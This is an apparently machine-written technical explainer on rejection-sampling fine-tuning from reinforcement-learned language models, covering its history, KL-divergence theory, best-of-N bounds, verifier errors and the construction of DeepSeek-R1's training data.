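# Rejection sampling from a reinforcement-learned model to create fine-tuning data, and its effect on general capabilities

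## Background: using a trained model's answers as training data

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a language model on answers written by a language model. A developer draws several answers to each of many prompts, discards those that fail a check, and trains a model to reproduce the rest. In the version that became well known in January 2025, the answers come from a model already trained with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes answers and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward.

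RL works best where a machine can check the answers, mostly in mathematics, code and similar puzzles. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on such tasks by RL alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the model became much better at reasoning, but its solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it stayed weak at writing and open-ended questions. Rejection sampling is one way to carry the reasoning over into a model that can also handle ordinary requests. It is harder to say how much of the improvement on ordinary requests comes from the sampling and how much from other things developers do at the same time.

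### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) gives the quantity to minimise as −Σ log p(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, x). The term at each position t is larger when the model assigned a lower probability to the actual next token, given the earlier tokens and the input x. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

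Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on a much smaller set of prompts with example answers, and usually counts only the answer tokens. The loss doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. The model learns to reproduce whatever the examples have in common, including their length, tone and language, so the result depends mostly on which examples are chosen.

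In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each one a number, and training raises the average score, so RL needs no example answers. For mathematics and code, the scorer can be a verifier, a program that compares the final result with a reference answer or runs the code against tests.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, shows how the adjustment works. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, sixteen in DeepSeek's runs. The verifier scores them all, and each answer i then receives an "advantage":

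Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains that training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the rewards don't push any answer's probability up or down. Clipping keeps updates small by limiting how much changing an answer's probability can improve the training objective in one update. A penalty on the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the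 model and a reference copy also keeps updates small.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network to estimate the reward the model is likely to get. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, which is why, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run it with far more samples per prompt. GRPO lowers the probability of wrong answers, whereas rejection sampling removes them from the data, so the model never trains on them.

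### The procedure

Developers vary the details, but the recipe usually runs like this:

1. **Collect prompts.** Most are problems with a known answer or a set of tests. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, used 7,500 competition mathematics problems from a dataset called MATH and 2,342 programming problems from one called APPS.
2. **Sample several answers to each from the RL checkpoint**, the saved copy of the model after RL. The temperature, a setting that controls randomness, has to be high enough for the answers to differ. Singh and colleagues, who sampled from models without prior RL, drew 32 answers per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem at a temperature of 0.7.
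3. **Check correctness.** A program compares final answers or runs tests. Where no program can decide, a second model can compare the answer with a reference solution.
4. **Filter for form.** A correct answer may still be unpleasant to read, and developers remove those that switch language or ramble. They may also strip out near-duplicates and limit how many answers one problem contributes. Singh and colleagues set the limit at ten, because easy problems otherwise dominate the data.
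5. **Add general data**: writing, factual questions, translation, chat. Developers often take this material from an existing SFT collection. DeepSeek-R1's mixture had about 200,000 such samples beside 600,000 for reasoning.
6. **Fine-tune** a model on the mixture.
7. **Often, run RL again**, this time with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correctness.

Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), an analysis from the day after the model's release, uses "rejection sampling" to cover sampling, general data and fine-tuning, and describes this combined stage as the one that starts to restore general abilities. The description is fair, but strictly speaking, rejection sampling is only the drawing and filtering of answers, and in this recipe it applies mainly to the reasoning data. An improvement in the finished model's letter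 writing, for example, may come from the general data, and some of it could come from how the developer ran the fine-tuning (the starting weights, duration and learning rate).

Developers also differ on how many answers they keep. If a model solves an easy problem in 12 of 16 attempts and a harder one in 1 of 16, keeping every correct answer adds twelve answers to the easy problem and one to the harder problem to the training data. With best-of-N, the developer samples N answers to each problem and keeps only the one a scoring model rates highest, so each problem contributes one answer. Best-of-N is of little use with a verifier that only marks answers right or wrong, because all correct answers tie. It also keeps an answer when all N are bad, unless the developer sets a minimum score.

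The kept answers can be used to fine-tune either the RL checkpoint or the base model. Continuing from the RL checkpoint keeps all the changes RL made to the model. Restarting from the base model discards them, so the new model can learn what RL taught only through the text of the kept answers. Singh and colleagues compared the two options over repeated rounds of sampling and training, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. Scores were similar on APPS, the task they trained on. On HumanEval, a programming test outside the training data, restarting from the base model each round did substantially better than continuing from the previous round's model. This is fairly weak evidence that restarting protects other abilities, since it comes from one model and one pair of programming tests.

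### Origins, 2021 to 2023

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used "rejection sampling" for a method that involved no training on the selected answers. The system was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that had learned from human demonstrations to search the web and answer questions. The method drew 4, 16 or 64 answers, mostly from this supervised model, and a reward model trained on human comparisons selected the one to show. Human judges preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the supervised model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained by RL against the same reward model. Best-of-64 sampling required computing 64 answers to every question, which training on the selected answers would avoid.

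In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on its own selected answers. They sampled one answer per problem from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and kept the reasoning that led to the correct result. When the model failed, they gave it the correct result as a hint, kept any reasoning that then reached it, and deleted the hint. Each round, they retrained the original GPT-J on the new collection to avoid overfitting. The model reached 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 73.0% for a model thirty times larger trained to answer without reasoning. However, when Singh and colleagues tried using hints, they got many more solutions with a correct result but faulty reasoning, which checking only the final answer does not catch.

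Three variants followed in 2023:

- In April Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, sampled from the current version of a chat model, kept the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest, trained that same model further on the winners, and repeated.
- In August Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, worked on machine translation. They sampled translations from the current model and kept those above a reward threshold, which they raised with each round of fine-tuning. They left the original human translations in the mixture so that the model would not drift too far.
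- The same month Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave rejection-sampling fine-tuning its name. They sampled up to 100 answers per question from LLaMA models that had already learned from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They kept correct solutions with valid arithmetic, one for each distinct list of equations, and trained the pretrained model on these together with the original solutions.

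Yuan and colleagues' results show that the kept answers need to be varied as well as correct. Accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 35.9% after plain SFT to 41.7% with its own samples, and to 49.3% with samples pooled from several models. The 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing from its own samples. It got 88.7 of every 100 attempts right, but the correct ones averaged only 2.78 distinct solution paths per question, compared with more than five for the smaller models.

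Meta used rejection sampling for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. None of the three 2023 papers started from a model that had been through RL with a verifier, and the early work gives little evidence about general ability. Singh and colleagues compared their method with STaR, ReST and rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and listed theirs as the only one evaluated on held-out tasks. They tested their models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied and difficult tasks, and saw no major drop on any task. This is mildly reassuring, though the models had trained on only a few thousand problems.

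### Forgetting, and who wrote the answers

Catastrophic forgetting is a marked loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. Kumar and colleagues list it among the main challenges of post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Showing that it has happened requires a score from before the new training, because a model that writes poorly after RL may never have written well. Base models, for example, are poor at writing letters. Dong and colleagues mention a related problem, the "alignment tax", which is a fall in performance that can accompany training towards human preferences. The usual protection against forgetting is replay, which means mixing data for the earlier abilities into the new training.

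How much a model forgets may depend on where the answers it trains on come from. Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just generated, and off-policy when they come from another model or an older copy of itself. ("Policy" is the RL term for the model seen as a probability distribution over answers.) GRPO stays close to on-policy because the developer keeps sampling new answers from the latest version. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses a fixed batch of answers. If the developer continues training the checkpoint that generated the batch, the first update is on-policy, but later ones become less so as the weights change. Gulcehre and colleagues show this in their derivation, where the part of the gradient from the model's own samples resembles that of ordinary online RL only at the start of training.

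If training restarts from the base model, the data is off-policy from the first step, because the model being trained didn't write the answers. The same is true when a teacher model writes them. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) calls its procedure "rejection fine-tuning" even though a separate model, such as GPT-4, writes the answers. In on-policy distillation, a newer alternative, the student writes the answers and a teacher supplies target probabilities for each token.

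In an early comparison, Singh and colleagues trained a model on one solution to each of about 5,000 mathematics questions, using either human-written solutions or the model's own. The model's own solutions gave the better result. They suggested that this was because such solutions are closer to what the model would produce anyway, but the experiment did not test that explanation directly.

### Measuring the effect

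Six benchmarks come up repeatedly in work on this question:

- **AIME**: problems from an American school mathematics competition, each with a whole number as its answer.
- **LiveCodeBench**: recent programming-contest problems, which a program marks by running the submitted code on tests.
- **IFEval**: instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format.
- **AlpacaEval**: open-ended requests, where a judge model compares the answer with another model's and reports how often it wins.
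- **MMLU**: multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects.
- **SimpleQA**: short factual questions with a single correct answer, which the model has to recall.

AIME and LiveCodeBench test skills close to those the verifier rewards. The other four benchmarks are closer to what people mean by general capability, though MMLU includes many mathematics and science questions, and better reasoning alone can raise its score.

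The evidence on how the recipe affects such scores is uneven. A derivation can show how selection changes the mix of training answers, given stated assumptions about the verifier, but it cannot predict what a network will forget. Developers' reports give scores before and after each stage on full-size models, but a stage usually changes both the data and the training settings, so a rise or fall seldom has a single explanation. Controlled experiments can vary one thing at a time, though mostly on smaller models and in shorter runs. Tests of released models can expose faults that a check for correct answers would miss, but outsiders usually cannot rerun the training to learn which step caused them.

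## Theory: what selecting samples does to the training data

The prompts, the sampling model and the verifier determine the distribution of accepted answers. Elementary probability is enough to derive this distribution, calculate its distance from the sampling model's own distribution, and show when training on the accepted answers amounts to a form of RL.

### The distribution of the kept answers

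Write π(y | x) for the probability that the sampling model gives answer y to prompt x, and let v(x, y) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The pass rate is the total probability of the correct answers:

p(x) = Σ π(y | x) v(x, y)

A kept answer is a draw from the model on the condition that the draw is correct, so its distribution is

π₊(y | x) = π(y | x) v(x, y) / p(x)

Keeping only correct answers reduces the probability of every wrong answer to zero and multiplies the probability of every correct one by 1/p, where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. If a model solves a problem by algebra three times as often as by trial and error, the ratio among its kept answers is still three to one on average. The filter cannot add a solution that the model never produces. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) points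 out that a model that never gets a problem right has nothing to learn from in its own samples, however sophisticated the algorithm.

The KL divergence between the two distributions follows in one step, because the ratio π₊/π equals 1/p for every kept answer:

KL(π₊ ‖ π) = Σ π₊ log(π₊/π) = −log p

The KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the original, −ln(pass rate), is 0.11 for a pass rate of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 2.30 for 0.1. Filtering therefore hardly changes the distribution on problems the model already solves, but changes it a lot on problems it usually fails.

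Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proved that no smaller change would do. For any distribution q that gives only correct answers,

KL(q ‖ π) = KL(q ‖ π₊) − log p

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals π₊. Filtering the model's own answers therefore stays closer to the original model than any other way to always answer a prompt correctly.

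SFT trains a model one token at a time. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that the filter changes a token's probability according to how much that token affects the chance of success. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and attempts succeed 50.5% of the time after one and 49.5% of the time after the other. Among successful attempts, the split between the two tokens is 50.5 to 49.5, almost the same as before filtering. If the success rates were 90% and 10%, the split would be 90 to 10.

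The filter therefore doesn't change how common a wording is if that wording is unrelated to correctness, but it makes any habit that correlates with correctness more common, even if the habit doesn't help. If half of a model's answers are long, and 60% of the long answers are correct compared with 40% of the short ones, then 60% of the kept answers are long.

### Best-of-N

To find how far best-of-N moves the distribution, rank all possible answers by score and let u be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given one. If no two answers tie and no single answer is common, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a random answer. All N draws fall below u with probability uᴺ, so the best of them has density N·uᴺ⁻¹. Averaging log(N·uᴺ⁻¹) over that density gives

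KL(best-of-N ‖ π) = log N − (N − 1)/N

The result is 1.84 for 16 samples and 3.17 for 64, so four times the sampling adds only 1.33.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula, which researchers long quoted as exact, is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large N becomes, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, which is again −log p with p equal to one half, while the formula grows without limit. The paper also showed that the formula's error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ if scores are distinct and no answer has a probability above δ. For long texts δ is tiny, so the formula works well with a fine-grained reward model, but it works badly with a verifier that gives only two scores.

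Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, later proved the bound for rewards that can tie, under a weaker assumption, and gave matching bounds for other measures of distance. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds the divergence for a softer rule that picks one of the N answers at random, favouring higher scores. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the bound to compare best-of-N with KL-penalised RL as answers grow very long.

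A developer can also keep every answer whose score passes a threshold. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options. One had reliably high scores, and the other 99 had mediocre averages with a wide spread. A fairly high threshold picked out the reliable option and raised the average score. But a very high threshold favoured the options that occasionally scored near the maximum by luck, and the average fell below its starting point.

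### How fitting kept answers relates to RL

RL with a KL penalty trades reward against distance from the original model. With penalty weight β, the optimal policy is proportional to π(y | x)·exp(v/β). This policy multiplies the weight of a wrong answer, relative to a correct one, by exp(−1/β), which is about 0.00005 for β = 0.1. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that this policy approaches π₊ as β shrinks to zero, so filtering and lightly penalised RL have nearly the same optimum.

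*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) reaches the penalised optimum by sampling alone. It accepts each sample with probability exp((r − r_max)/α), where r is the reward, r_max is its maximum possible value and α is the penalty weight. If the reward only marks answers right or wrong, this rule keeps every correct answer and an occasional wrong one. The paper studies image-type generators, but its argument is general.

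The two methods also take the same first step, if the model in training is the one that wrote the samples. Let θ stand for the model's weights and ∇ for the gradient, the direction of change in θ that raises a quantity fastest. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

∇p(x) = Σ over correct y of π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x)

SFT on a kept answer moves the weights along ∇log π(y | x). If the developer draws N answers per prompt and trains on all the correct ones, the expected total gradient for that prompt is N times the sum above, or N·∇p(x). Over all prompts, SFT on every kept answer therefore raises the average pass rate, as RL with a right-or-wrong reward does. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) gives the share of answers kept as the scale factor between the two updates, so they differ in size but not in direction.

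The result changes if the developer averages over each prompt's kept answers before summing across prompts, so that each prompt counts equally. A prompt's expected contribution is then the average of ∇log π over its correct answers, which is ∇p(x)/p(x), or ∇log p(x). A prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 now has ten times the weight it had before.

The factor of ten is the limit for unlimited sampling. With N samples, a hard prompt may yield no correct answer and drop out of the training data. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the expected update then follows the gradient of a truncated version of the logarithm, which gives ∇p(x) a weight of (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/p. Davis and Recht derived the corresponding weight for an idealised form of GRPO, which is 1/√(p(1 − p)).

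| Method | Weight on ∇p at pass rate 0.9 | Weight on ∇p at pass rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit all kept answers | 1 | 1 |
| Equal weight per prompt, 16 samples | 1.11 | 8.15 |
| Equal weight per prompt, unlimited samples | 1.11 | 10 |
| GRPO, idealised | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Only the ratio within a row matters, because the learning rate can compensate for a common factor. Fitting all kept answers gives these two prompts equal weight, and so does GRPO, though GRPO gives less weight to a prompt with a pass rate near one half.

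Researchers disagree about which weighting is better. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* treats the logarithm as the principled goal because ordinary supervised learning maximises it, and reports better results than GRPO in all the settings it tested. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm, because a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same optimum under any of these weightings, which is to always answer correctly. They expect the best choice to depend on the task. But real training stops well short of that optimum, so the weighting still determines which prompts improve first.

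### What changes after the first step

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning matches RL exactly only for the first update, because later updates still use the old batch. Russo describes these later updates as supervised steps towards a frozen target, the π₊ of the original sampler.

Reaching that target would still be a good result, and there is a guarantee along the way. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, showed that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the RL objective. The argument uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, with u as the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an answer. If p₀ is the sampler's pass rate on a prompt, then

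new pass rate ≥ p₀ · (1 + average over kept answers of log(new probability / old probability))

The two sides of the bound are equal at the start, when every ratio is 1. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, stress that the bound loosens as the model moves away from the sampler. If a prompt starts with a pass rate of 0.1 and the model learns π₊ perfectly, the bound guarantees a pass rate of only 0.33, although the true figure is 1. A loose bound is therefore a poor measure of how well the training has worked.

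Russo's guarantee depends on how closely the model fits the kept answers. If the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by Δ per answer, its pass rate falls short of the ideal by at most √(Δ/2). This bound is hard to use for long answers, because an excess of only 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens makes Δ equal to 1, which allows a shortfall of up to 71 percentage points.

### Restarting from the base model

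When training restarts from the base model, the data is off-policy, so even the first update does not match the gradient of the base model's pass rate. To match it, a developer would have to weight each answer by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the RL checkpoint. For a long answer, that ratio is the product of many token ratios. If the base model were 1% less likely than the checkpoint to write each of 1,000 tokens, the weight would be about 0.00004. SFT omits this weighting and imitates the checkpoint's correct answers.

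Filtering also changes the data's distance from the base model. Suppose the base model solves a problem 10% of the time and the RL checkpoint solves it 90% of the time. Filtering moves the data only 0.11 from the RL checkpoint, but by the identity that Shenfeld and colleagues proved, the filtered data is at least 2.30 from the base model. The distance is exactly 2.30 only if both models distribute their correct answers in the same way. They usually won't, since RL tends to change the length and style of solutions as well as their accuracy. So a high pass rate, which keeps the data close to the RL checkpoint, doesn't mean that restarting is a small change.

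Losing the equivalence does not necessarily make the result worse. Imitating a stronger model can raise the base model's pass rate on problems it almost never solves by itself, where RL would have few successes to learn from. But the developer loses the theoretical assurance that training raises the model's pass rate without moving it far from where it started.

### What discarding failures loses

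At the first on-policy step, discarding wrong answers does not change the average direction of the update, because answers with a reward of 0 contribute nothing to it. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which changes the weights on right and wrong answers, but these changes cancel on average and mainly reduce noise.

Discarding incorrect answers is a greater disadvantage when the batch is fixed. Suppose a model makes the same sign error in 40% of its attempts at a problem. The kept answers contain no example of the error, so SFT can make it less likely only indirectly, by raising the probability of what the correct solutions contain instead. RL can lower the error's probability directly, and it can draw new samples that show which errors remain.

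*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that leaving out failures also makes training more stable, because it puts a ceiling on the objective. If training instead keeps pushing down old wrong answers that the model has stopped producing, their log-probabilities can fall without limit and the model can break down. Leaving out failures also keeps the model nearer to its sampler and limits how far it can improve before the developer must sample again, though experiments are needed to show how much this matters in practice.

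### Two prompts, sixteen samples each

A numerical example shows the effects of pass rates and verifier errors. A model solves one problem with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and samples 16 answers to each. The verifier in the last two rows accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones.

| | Pass rate 0.9 | Pass rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected correct answers | 14.4 | 1.6 |
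| Chance of no correct answer | practically zero | 19% |
| Expected wrong answers accepted | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | 0.6% | 31% |

Nine tenths of the correct answers come from the easy problem, though the model has the least to learn from it. The probability that all 16 answers to the hard problem are wrong is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%.

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. If the verifier accepts a fraction ε of wrong answers, the wrong share of accepted answers is ε(1 − p)/(p + ε(1 − p)). An error rate of 5% has a large effect on the hard problem because the verifier judges nine wrong answers for every correct one. In about one run in ten, all 16 attempts at the hard problem are wrong and the verifier accepts at least one of them, so the problem appears solved but the training data contains only wrong answers to it.

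The imbalance between easy and hard prompts also appears in real data. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) drew 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems from a small Qwen model and kept the correct ones, removing exact duplicates. The 34 hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers, about 7%. For five problems, none of the 192 answers was correct.

### Caps and the loss of variety

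Capping the number of answers per prompt partly corrects this imbalance. The limit of ten that Singh and colleagues used would cut the easy problem from about 14 answers to ten and leave the hard one almost unchanged, raising the hard problem's share of the correct answers from 10% to 14%. Shenfeld and colleagues used a stricter version to build SFT data for mathematics, sampling up to 16 answers per prompt and keeping one correct answer. This gives every solved prompt equal weight. In the on-policy case, that means following the truncated logarithm of the pass rate.

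However, the cap makes verifier errors more harmful. In the example above, wrong answers make up about 5% of the answers the faulty verifier accepts across the two problems. Keeping one accepted answer per problem at random raises that share to about 15%, because most of the discarded answers are reliable ones to the easy problem. A strict cap is safer when the verifier makes few mistakes or when problems with low pass rates get a second check.

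A cap can also reduce variety. With unlimited samples, the filter preserves the relative frequency of every correct solution, but a finite sample can miss rare ones. Suppose 5% of a model's correct solutions use an unusual method. A set of 14 kept answers will omit that method about half the time, and a set of four will omit it 81% of the time. If the developer repeats the process, a method missing from one round's data becomes rarer in the next round's samples, and the procedure has no step that restores it. Keeping one answer for each distinct method, as Yuan and colleagues did with lists of equations, works better than keeping answers at random.

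RL may reduce the variety of solutions before the filter runs. If the checkpoint has learned to rely on one way of solving a problem, even a perfect filter can only select from that narrower range.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is asymmetric, and its two directions penalise different mistakes when a model learns to imitate a target distribution. Forward KL, KL(target ‖ model), is large when the model gives little probability to something the target often produces. Reverse KL, KL(model ‖ target), is large when the model often produces something the target rarely produces.

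For a simple case, let the target use correct solutions A and B half the time each and never give the wrong answer C.

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | infinite | 0.69 |
| 45% A, 45% B, 10% C | 0.11 | infinite |

Forward KL is lower for the second model, which covers both solutions but makes some errors, while reverse KL is lower for the first, which is always right but has lost B.

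SFT minimises forward KL, because its average loss on kept answers equals KL(target ‖ model) plus a constant that training cannot change. RL with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL to the penalised optimum described earlier. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that minimising reverse KL is why models often become more accurate and less varied after RL. They trained models to write computer-checkable proofs in the language Lean, using an objective that can be adjusted between forward and reverse KL. Models trained near forward KL proved the most theorems when given 256 attempts, while those trained near reverse KL did best with a single attempt. This supports their account, at least for one kind of task.

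SFT minimizes forward KL, which trains the model to cover everything in its target. This does not imply that SFT should forget less than RL, because the target is the set of kept answers. If those answers are all long mathematical solutions, covering them does nothing to preserve the model's letter writing.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters when measuring how far training has moved a model from its starting point. The −log p result is for KL(filtered ‖ original). The reverse, KL(original ‖ filtered), is infinite if the original model makes any mistakes, because the filtered distribution gives those mistakes zero probability. For best-of-16, the bound is 1.84 for KL(best-of-16 ‖ original) and, by Mroueh's calculation, 12.2 for the reverse. A trained network never gives an answer exactly zero probability, so the measured KL(original ‖ tuned) stays finite, but figures for the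 two directions are not comparable. Shenfeld and colleagues use KL(original ‖ tuned) to test whether divergence predicts forgetting.

### Beyond the sampled prompts

These formulas apply to one prompt at a time, and only to prompts in the training set. For a mathematics problem in the data, π₊ specifies what the model should write. If the data contain no requests to draft a letter, such a request has no π₊ and contributes no term to the training loss. Two networks that give identical answers to every sampled problem would therefore have the same loss, even if they wrote very different letters.

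The effect on the letter depends on how the network shares its weights between tasks, and on the starting weights, the learning rate and the length of training. Russo's exact results do not account for finite data or the limits of real networks. Beirami and colleagues treat a small KL divergence as a sign that a model has kept its abilities, which is reasonable for the prompts they average over. Extending this to other prompts requires assuming that a small change on the mathematics problems goes with a small change elsewhere, which the theory does not establish.

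## The DeepSeek-R1 dataset and its scores at each stage

DeepSeek published test scores for each checkpoint leading to R1 and counts of the data used to train it. The first account appeared in January 2025. A peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), followed in *Nature* in September, and its supplement contains most of the detail on the data.

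### The checkpoints

R1 is built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek also used SFT and RL to turn this base model into DeepSeek-V3, a chat model that does not reason at length. V3 helped produce R1's training data, and its scores are a useful comparison.

| Checkpoint | Starting weights | Training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | RL on reasoning problems |
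| R1 Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on a few thousand "cold-start" samples |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1 | RL on reasoning problems |
| R1 Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 samples |
| R1 | Dev3 | RL on reasoning problems, with general requests added near the end |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL alone. Over 10,400 steps of GRPO, with 32 questions per step, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 contains none of R1-Zero's weights, but DeepSeek used R1-Zero's answers to make R1's cold-start samples.

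To build those samples, DeepSeek drew several answers per prompt from R1-Zero and kept the ones that were correct and readable. V3 then rewrote them, translating any mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question. DeepSeek wanted the reasoning to sound like someone thinking aloud in the first person. Human annotators rewrote some of it that way, a language model imitated their versions, and people checked the results. The pipeline uses rejection sampling from an RL-trained model twice, on a small scale for Dev1 and a large scale for Dev3.

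The RL stage that produced Dev2 used mathematics, programming, science and logic problems. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

### The restart from the base model

The large SFT stage starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base rather than Dev2. According to the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used the RL checkpoint to create the new data, then retrained the base model on it for two epochs (passes through the data). The supplement lists the same starting point but two to three epochs.

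This is easy to miss because Guo and colleagues write in the main text only that they "apply rejection sampling and SFT once more", which sounds like further training of the same model. The journal article *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT* places the sampled data within the first RL stage, as if a single model had trained continuously.

Because training restarted from V3-Base, Dev3 never had Dev2's weights. If Dev3 scores lower than Dev2 on some test, the samples failed to transfer that ability, which is not forgetting in the strict sense. To see whether the SFT stage itself caused forgetting, one has to compare Dev3 with V3-Base.

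### How DeepSeek selected the reasoning samples

DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt from Dev2 and kept only the correct ones. The first RL stage had used only problems that a fixed rule could grade. For the SFT data, DeepSeek added problems that a fixed rule could not grade and used V3 to judge the answers. V3 received the question, a reference answer and the sampled answer, and generated an analysis before labelling the sampled answer correct or incorrect.

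The supplement includes an example of the judge's instructions, which define a correct answer as one that matches the reference in both reasoning and conclusion, without any errors or omissions. An incorrect answer has major errors or misses the point completely. An answer with one small slip fits neither definition, so the instructions don't settle how strictly to grade it. DeepSeek does not report how often the judge was wrong. Any wrong answers it accepted would be most common among the problems that Dev2 usually failed, for the reasons given in the previous section.

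DeepSeek then removed answers whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, because Dev2's output was sometimes chaotic and hard to read. In one published sample, for example, the task is to write a small Python class. The reasoning works out the methods in plain text, and only the final answer contains a formatted code block.

DeepSeek leaves out some details that the theory depends on: how many answers it drew per prompt, how many prompts it used, and whether it limited the number of answers per problem. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far easy problems dominate the data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post by a researcher on AI governance, objects that the supplement gives detailed counts of the mathematics and code problems without explaining where they came from. The criticism is fair for mathematics. DeepSeek does name public textbooks and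 online repositories as sources for the science and logic problems, though only in general terms.

### The general data

For the general data, DeepSeek instead reused parts of the SFT collection it had made for V3, covering writing, factual questions, translation and "self-cognition" (questions about the model itself). It also added software-engineering data, such as program repair and web-page development.

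R1 reasons before it answers, but the V3 collection was ordinary chat data. For some of the general tasks, DeepSeek therefore prompted V3 to write out its reasoning before answering, and human annotators checked the output for accuracy. One sample, a request for a short poem with a set last line, has several paragraphs of planning about theme and rhyme before the poem. Simple messages such as "hello" got a reply with no reasoning.

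V3, not the RL checkpoint, wrote the reasoning in the general samples. If Dev3 writes better poems than Dev2, the improvement therefore cannot come from selecting good poems written by Dev2.

The software-engineering data probably didn't come from rejection sampling either. DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* that it used little RL on such tasks because they take too long to evaluate, and it lists rejection sampling on software-engineering data as a possible improvement for future versions.

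### Samples and tokens

The supplement gives the number of samples in each domain and their average length. Multiplying the two gives each domain's share of the tokens.

| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49.1% | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26.2% | 36.4% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
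| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% | 100% |

General data make up 22% of the samples but only about 6% of the tokens, because a reasoning sample is on average more than four times as long. General data provide about 6% of the training signal if the training code weights every token's loss equally, but 22% if it first averages the loss within each sample. DeepSeek's published settings do not specify which method it used.

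The whole dataset contains about 4.3 billion tokens, which is about 0.03% of the number used to pretrain V3-Base. Roughly 250 million of the dataset's tokens, or 6%, are general, which is still a large amount of text.

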